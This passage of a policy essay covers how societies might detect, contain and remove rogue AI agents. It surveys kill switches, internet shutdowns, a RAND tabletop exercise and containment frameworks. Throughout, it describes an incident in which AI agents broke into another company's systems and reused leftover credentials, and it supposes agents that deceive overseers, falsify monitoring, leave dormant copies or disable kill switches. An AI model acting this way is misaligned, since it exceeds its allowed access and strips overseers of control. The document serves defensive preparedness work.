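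Alarms are badly suited to slow changes. A half-hour rule takes effect only after a triggering event, and an agent whose goal drifts a little each day may never do anything that looks like an incident. An attacker can also make a fast attack hard to notice. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could stop probing once it had infected everything it could, then stay dormant on more than 75,000 machines. They thought that if Slammer had done this after ten minutes, people might have needed days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

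Statistics can reveal problems that alarms miss. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the runs. Each case may have looked harmless on its own, but a weekly chart would have shown the trend. To make that chart, however, someone would have had to decide beforehand what to count, and OpenAI chose its measures after it knew what had gone wrong.

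### Laws that take years

Governments respond even more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. By his account, it took about four years for AI to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He thinks the first serious government measures are at least a year behind the technology.

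As with a worm, the effect of a delay depends on how many doublings fit into it. METR estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a law took three years to pass and the trend lasted that long, which it might not, that length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. Models that could handle about three days of skilled work when legislators began would have given way to models that could handle more than a decade of it by the time the law passed.

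Legislating slowly has advantages. Amodei, whose company any such law would regulate, accepts that governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them in a hurry. He also argues that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless work for companies and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which California, New York and Illinois have passed. Some state legislatures can evidently move faster than Congress, at least when they require information rather than changes to the models.

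A law that lists specific tests might be out of date before it took effect, but a requirement to report incidents promptly would be as useful for much more capable agents as for today's. Governments need such a requirement. Australia, for example, didn't learn of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September.

Amodei now wants the US government to require outside testing of the most capable models and to have the power to block any that pose unacceptable risks. He compares this to aircraft regulation. An agency with this power could act on a new danger without waiting for a new law, but Congress would first have to create the power. The power would also do little about agents like those of July unless it covered models that companies use only internally, because most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

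Slowing AI development would help in the same way as speeding up the response. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, a law that took three years to pass would come after five doublings instead of ten, and models would have improved about 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. But governments would probably have to help arrange the slowdown, and their work on it would face the same delays.

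## Whether a rogue AI could be removed from the internet

If rogue agents spread before anyone stopped them, people would have to find them, cut them off and keep them from coming back. Police have done this with ordinary malware, though not always for long. In January 2021 police from several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet of more than a million computers. In April they used those servers to delete the program from infected machines, but criminals had rebuilt the botnet by November.

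Rogue AI agents might have no central servers to take over, and they could respond to attempts to remove them. But they would need a model and expensive chips, so people would have more ways to cut them off.

### Switching off one system

If the agents are running in one known place, removing them can be as simple as unplugging a cable. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the think tank RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. July's break-in supports this, since OpenAI could end its agents' runs and Hugging Face removed them by cutting their network access.

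*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, lists six responses, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | Developer, or the company using the agent | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
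| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running elsewhere |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies | They miss one of its connections |
| Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it has computers abroad |

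Revoking a rogue agent's credentials does little harm to anyone else, but people can revoke only the ones they know about. In July, OpenAI's agents regained control of Artifactory with material left over from an earlier break-in. A company that isn't sure what an agent has taken can replace every credential it has issued. That would lock out its own staff for a while, but it would be much less disruptive than the later steps.

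Cutting off the model works only while somebody responsible controls it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that licenses a closed model to a smaller firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The developer then cannot switch the agent off, even though nobody has stolen the model. Theft would cause the same problem, which is one reason *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to help protect model weights.

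Cutting a data centre's power is less useful as a last resort than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do so quickly, and that a court order would be the most realistic route if companies refused to act. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Stopping the backup generators would probably require help from the same operator who had failed to switch off the computers.

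These failures could also happen together. A capable agent might deceive the people who could order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody saw a reason to order one.

Two US congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. The British government rejected a similar idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). That is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but Britain would still need a way to stop agents running on British machines.

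Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Withholding the message would stop hidden copies of a rogue AI without anyone having to find them. But the scheme would do nothing about chips already in use, and an attacker who blocked the message could shut down every data centre that depended on it.

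### Three ways to fight a rogue AI worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a scenario in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

The most violent way to remove a rogue AI from the internet is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that would produce sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Near its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it.

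Many computers would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. The strongest part of each explosion's pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

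The pulses could wreck electricity grids while the AI kept running in shielded buildings, leaving people less able to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for agents to spread and coordinate. Vermeer looks at three ways to do this.

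One way to cut a rogue AI off from the internet is to attack routing, which determines the path data takes. The internet consists of many separately owned networks. Each announces the addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on. If a network withdraws its announcements, its computers may still work, but other networks can't find a path to them. Facebook's address servers became unreachable this way in 2021.

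If all the largest networks withdrew their route announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But different companies own these networks, most of which are probably outside the United States. The US government would have to control nearly all of them at the same time. The networks' monitoring systems might treat the shutdown as a fault and reverse it, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

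Another target is the domain name system, which translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of these organisations are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more practical approach.

Other servers keep their own copies of the directory, so names would go on working for a while. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then most people wouldn't be able to open a website, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses could carry on. The shutdown might therefore hurt people more than the AI.

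The third approach is to physically disconnect the internet. Networks connect to one another at more than 1,500 exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. But satellites, connections within countries and large companies' private links would remain. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet in time.

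A partial shutdown would do more to stop agents from copying models than from exchanging messages. Over a connection slowed to 10 megabits per second, copying even a 27-gigabyte model would take six hours, but sending a 1,000-character message would take less than a thousandth of a second.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, and water and power systems. It wouldn't remove the AI, so people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.

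Vermeer's last option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might struggle to find computing power. But people would have to keep control of the hunter/killer AI, and the limits needed for that might make it too weak to win.

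Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the others, though highly speculative. One crude precedent, the Welchia worm, isn't encouraging. Released in August 2003, it removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Blaster used, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself once a computer's clock reached 2004. Vermeer would like digital vermin to have a kill switch too, but notes that a rogue AI might find and use it.

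### Choosing a response without knowing the attacker

Officials might have to choose between such measures before they know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, including all 11 in the last run, and analysts filled the rest.

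The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives were unknown, were spreading worldwide and had started taking over factories.

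Participants found it very hard to choose a response without knowing who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If rogue agents were responsible, participants wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The US could hardly do both, so participants looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure.

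In the July incident, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, by searching the files the agents had stored. Requiring AI companies to search their systems promptly after a major unexplained attack might save more time in identifying the attacker than better analysis of the attack itself.

Coordination was another problem. Participants in all four runs wanted to work with companies and foreign governments, and thought a back channel to China would help. One group wanted secure communications because the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. China may be receptive, since its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

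These answers are hard to combine with Vermeer's internet shutdown, which would cut many of the connections people need for coordination. Officials would have to set up another way to communicate before shutting anything down.

Participants also wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems those were or how to take them offline safely. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

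Many participants thought it might be "nearly impossible to respond effectively" to such agents. But in the exercise, the agents had already spread worldwide, so this pessimism mainly reflects how unprepared officials felt and is not evidence that agents could spread that far.

### Stopping the agents and keeping them from coming back

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a catastrophic loss of control into two stages. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Neutralisation then removes the threat, so that people can safely switch those things back on.

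He sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 disrupts a single data centre at most. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down part of a network or a cloud region. Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as power on a large scale, and could affect billions of people's access to food, water and medical care. The measures that ended the July break-in belong in Class 0.

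Neutralisation matters because an AI could survive containment, for example by leaving dormant copies that restart when the network comes back or by persuading people that the danger has passed. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI mainly at this stage, since the hunter/killer can't cut off a rogue AI's power or network as quickly as the other measures can. This seems sensible, because a contained AI would also have less computing power to fight back with. The surest way to neutralise an AI would be to replace all the affected computers and networks, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage were close to existential.

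He suggests using each class of containment only when the incident's damage is on roughly the same scale as the damage containment would cause. Officials would also have to account for the chance that the threat isn't real or that containment fails. Suppose a shutdown would cost $500 billion, and officials think there is a 50% chance the threat is real and, if so, a 50% chance the shutdown would stop it. On average, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if success prevented more than $2 trillion of damage. If preparation halved the cost of the shutdown, that threshold would fall to $1 trillion.

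This is part of Gruetzemacher's case for resilience. He wants societies to be better able to survive a shutdown, so that leaders are more willing to order one when necessary. He also wants to prevent situations in which humans couldn't regain control. For example, robots could need regular permission from a human-controlled system, enforced by hardware that software couldn't override. Power plants could have physical off switches that nobody could disable over a network.

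Gruetzemacher argues that such measures are politically easier than slowing AI development. Some probably are, but installing new hardware in robots made around the world would still take a lot of international agreement. The framework also leaves out how people would detect an incident, confirm what was happening and coordinate across borders. The RAND participants struggled to confirm what was happening and to coordinate internationally.

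### Keeping services running without the network

The response to a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine is a clear example of resilience. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers by getting into power companies' control systems. Staff went to substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, without first having to remove the hackers from every computer. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover.

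Hospitals could similarly keep printed copies of essential records, and water companies could practise running pumps by hand. These preparations would help in any large outage, such as those of 2021 and 2024, so they are worth some expense even to someone who considers a rogue AI far-fetched. They would also make it safer to isolate part of a network on the mere suspicion that agents had got in.

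But manual operation requires enough staff who know how to do it, and companies often adopt automation to save on staff. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than people can protect against the risks. If a water company relied on an AI system to run its pumps, shutting that system down in an emergency could also cut off the water supply.

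### Small outbreaks and large ones

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He deliberately leaves out local measures and those that require long coordination with other countries, so his conclusion doesn't rule out a remedy for smaller outbreaks.

| Situation | Most useful response | Chance of removing the agents |
|---|---|---|
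| Agents running on their developer's machines | Stop the runs and replace credentials | High, if the developer acts |
| Agents elsewhere that use a commercial model | Close their accounts with the provider | Fairly high, but they may open others |
| A few copies on rented machines | Have cloud companies shut them down | Fairly high once somebody finds them |
| Thousands of hidden copies in many countries | Search for copies and fix the flaws they use | Uncertain, though people might keep their numbers down |
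| Agents worldwide that also control essential infrastructure | Isolate what people can and run services by hand | Low with existing tools |

These ratings are rough judgements, but they show that the difficulty of removing agents depends on more than how many there are. Ten thousand agents on one company's servers could be easier to remove than twenty hidden copies on machines in ten countries.

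Finding every copy of a rogue AI gets much harder as the number of copies grows. If there were ten copies and searchers had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have about a 90% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, that chance would fall to about 0.004%, and they would probably miss around ten.

Searchers could remove a rogue AI without finding every copy at once. If they removed copies so quickly that every two left only one successor on average, 1,000 copies would shrink to about one after ten generations. Fixing common security flaws and checking who rents powerful chips could help achieve this without shutting down the internet. The agents would try to adapt, so this rate might not last, but people could also keep improving their defences.

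Dormant copies are the main exception, because they can wait without spreading or doing anything suspicious. Their chances would still worsen over time, because owners replace old computers and fix security flaws, and a copy that became active after three years would be running a three-year-old model. It would be most dangerous if people had stopped looking for it by then.
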